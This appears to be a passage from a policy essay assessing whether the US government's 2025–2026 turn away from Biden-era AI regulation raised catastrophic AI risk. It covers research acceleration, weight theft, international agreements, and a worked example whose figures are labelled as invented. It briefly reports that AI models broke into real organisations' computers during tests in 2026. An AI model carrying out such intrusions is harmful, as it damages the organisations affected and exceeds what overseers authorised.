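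A second acceleration began after the turn, so its timing doesn't rule policy out. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These findings appear in long quotations in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using AI in its own research, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

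If more compute didn't cause the acceleration, quicker permits for data centres probably didn't either. That weakens the case for blaming the opportunity agenda, because governments mostly helped developers by getting them power, land and chips. But the estimate covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

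Policy may matter more from now on. In September Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him while Trump disagreed. A government that wanted a slower pace could have turned the companies' agreement into a rule. The turn seems to have had little effect on the pace of AI development so far, but governments may have lost their best chance to slow it down.

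### Theft of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a rival state that steals them gains the results of years of work. Biden's order made companies report how they protected their weights, but didn't require better protection. Trump's advisers cared about theft too, and their action plan treated it as a security problem.

Here the turn could have lowered the risk. RAND's finding means that the best protection depends on help from intelligence agencies, and a White House that sees AI as a national security issue has more reason to provide it. In its new policy, Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry defend itself against insiders, including chief executives, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*.

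There is little sign yet that government help has made model weights harder to steal. The administration also damaged its relationship with Anthropic, one of the companies it would need to work with. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

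### International agreement

An international agreement could let developers slow down without losing to foreign rivals, but it would need American support. The US government's rejection of global rules therefore made a strong agreement less likely.

It is unclear how likely an AI catastrophe was to begin with. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and France had chosen its agenda for the Paris summit before Trump returned to office. If Biden's policies had continued, the summits might have produced more shared tests and perhaps a common threshold for severe risk, but a treaty limiting frontier models would still have been a long way off.

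The case for an agreement has since grown stronger. In its November letter, Britain's AISI told Andy Burnham there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported. Two years of American opposition probably raised the risk, but how much depends on how likely an agreement would have been without it.

### Raised, unchanged or lowered?

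People who think the turn raised the risk can argue that governments gave up information and goodwill just as they were about to need them. A report on a training run might have contained little of interest in 2024, but by late 2026 unreleased models were speeding up research, and some models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan said no federal agency "has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong", in remarks reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

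The main argument for thinking the turn changed little is that Biden's executive order could not stop a company from releasing a model either. On this view, Trump removed a policy that was mostly paperwork. The testing agreements were voluntary, and Anthropic was already loosening its safety promises. Europe kept its rules for frontier models, and California has added some of its own.

But weak rules can lead to stronger ones. Biden was already considering stricter rules, and a department with two years of reports would have been better able to write them. This argument depends on Biden's successors wanting to go further, and Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shows that some Democrats were reluctant.

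The turn's security work plausibly lowered the risk, but this is unproven. Another argument is that an American lead gives defenders time, though this reduces the risk only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic gave selected partners early access to it. If a hostile state had built such a model first, it could have exploited the flaws instead. But the United States already had the lead in 2024, and American models carried out the break-ins of 2026.

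The last argument is that the turn avoided bad law. A hasty rule can do harm by giving officials power over companies they dislike. Mowshowitz reports that the policy writer Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who agree on little else about AI's future, both thought the testing scheme in Trump's draft order was probably worse than nothing. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that letting officials help choose who gets early access to a model could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department makes that fear reasonable, but Biden's reporting duty gave officials very little discretion to abuse. Ball also agreed with Trahan that frontier development needs a federal law.

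The evidence for 2025 best supports the view that the turn changed the risk little. The case that it raised the risk is stronger by late 2026, because the missing information had become more useful. The evidence that it lowered the risk is the weakest, though successful security work could change that.

### A worked example

Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone would have acted on an early warning. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how much the answer matters.

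Suppose there is a 10% chance that, within some period, a developer builds a model that will cause a catastrophe unless someone intervenes. Under the policies of 2024, the government gets a warning in time in 60% of such cases. After the turn, it gets one in 30%. If the government or the company acts on the warning, the action works 80% of the time. The risk is then

10% × (1 − chance of a warning × chance that someone acts × 80%)

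The last column supposes that better security work after the turn also cuts the chance of building such a model from 10% to 9.5%.

| Chance that someone acts on a warning | Risk if 2024 policies continue | Risk after the turn | Risk after the turn, with better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.76% | 9.88% | 9.39% |
| 20% | 9.04% | 9.52% | 9.04% |
| 50% | 7.60% | 8.80% | 8.36% |
| 90% | 5.68% | 7.84% | 7.45% |

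Without the security benefit, the turn always raises the risk in this example. The increase is about a tenth of a percentage point if almost nobody acts on warnings, which fits the view that little changed, and more than two points if people nearly always act. With the security benefit, the turn lowers the risk when the chance of action is below about 20% and raises it when the chance is higher. So two people can agree on every fact about Biden's order and still disagree about whether the turn raised the risk, because one of them thinks officials are more likely to act on warnings.

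The Trump administration was hostile to regulation but still acted on a warning about AI. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit the release of Mythos "set off alarm bells" in Washington, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and Trump signed the order within two months. An early draft would have made testing compulsory, Tom's Hardware reports, but the final order left it voluntary. Anthropic also chose to give the warning, whereas a reporting duty matters most when a company would rather say nothing.

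### What would separate the answers

Congress could begin by finding out what the Commerce Department did with any reports it received under Biden's order. Ending the reporting requirement mattered more if officials ever questioned a developer or changed a plan because of a report than if they never read the reports.

Europe provides a partial test of stronger rules. If the Commission orders a company to reduce a risk and the company changes its model worldwide, that would suggest binding powers can change companies' behavior in ways voluntary testing can't. If companies comply only on paper, the view that rules like Biden's changed little would be more plausible.

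The security argument needs evidence that companies have reached a higher standard of protection with government help. The best evidence would come from outsiders who tried to steal a model and failed. A successful theft by a foreign state would count heavily against the argument.

Company promises are easier to track. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If Congress then passes binding rules and companies restore their promises to pause, politics was probably holding them back. If they still refuse to restore them once their American rivals face the same rules, the turn is less to blame for Anthropic dropping its pledge.
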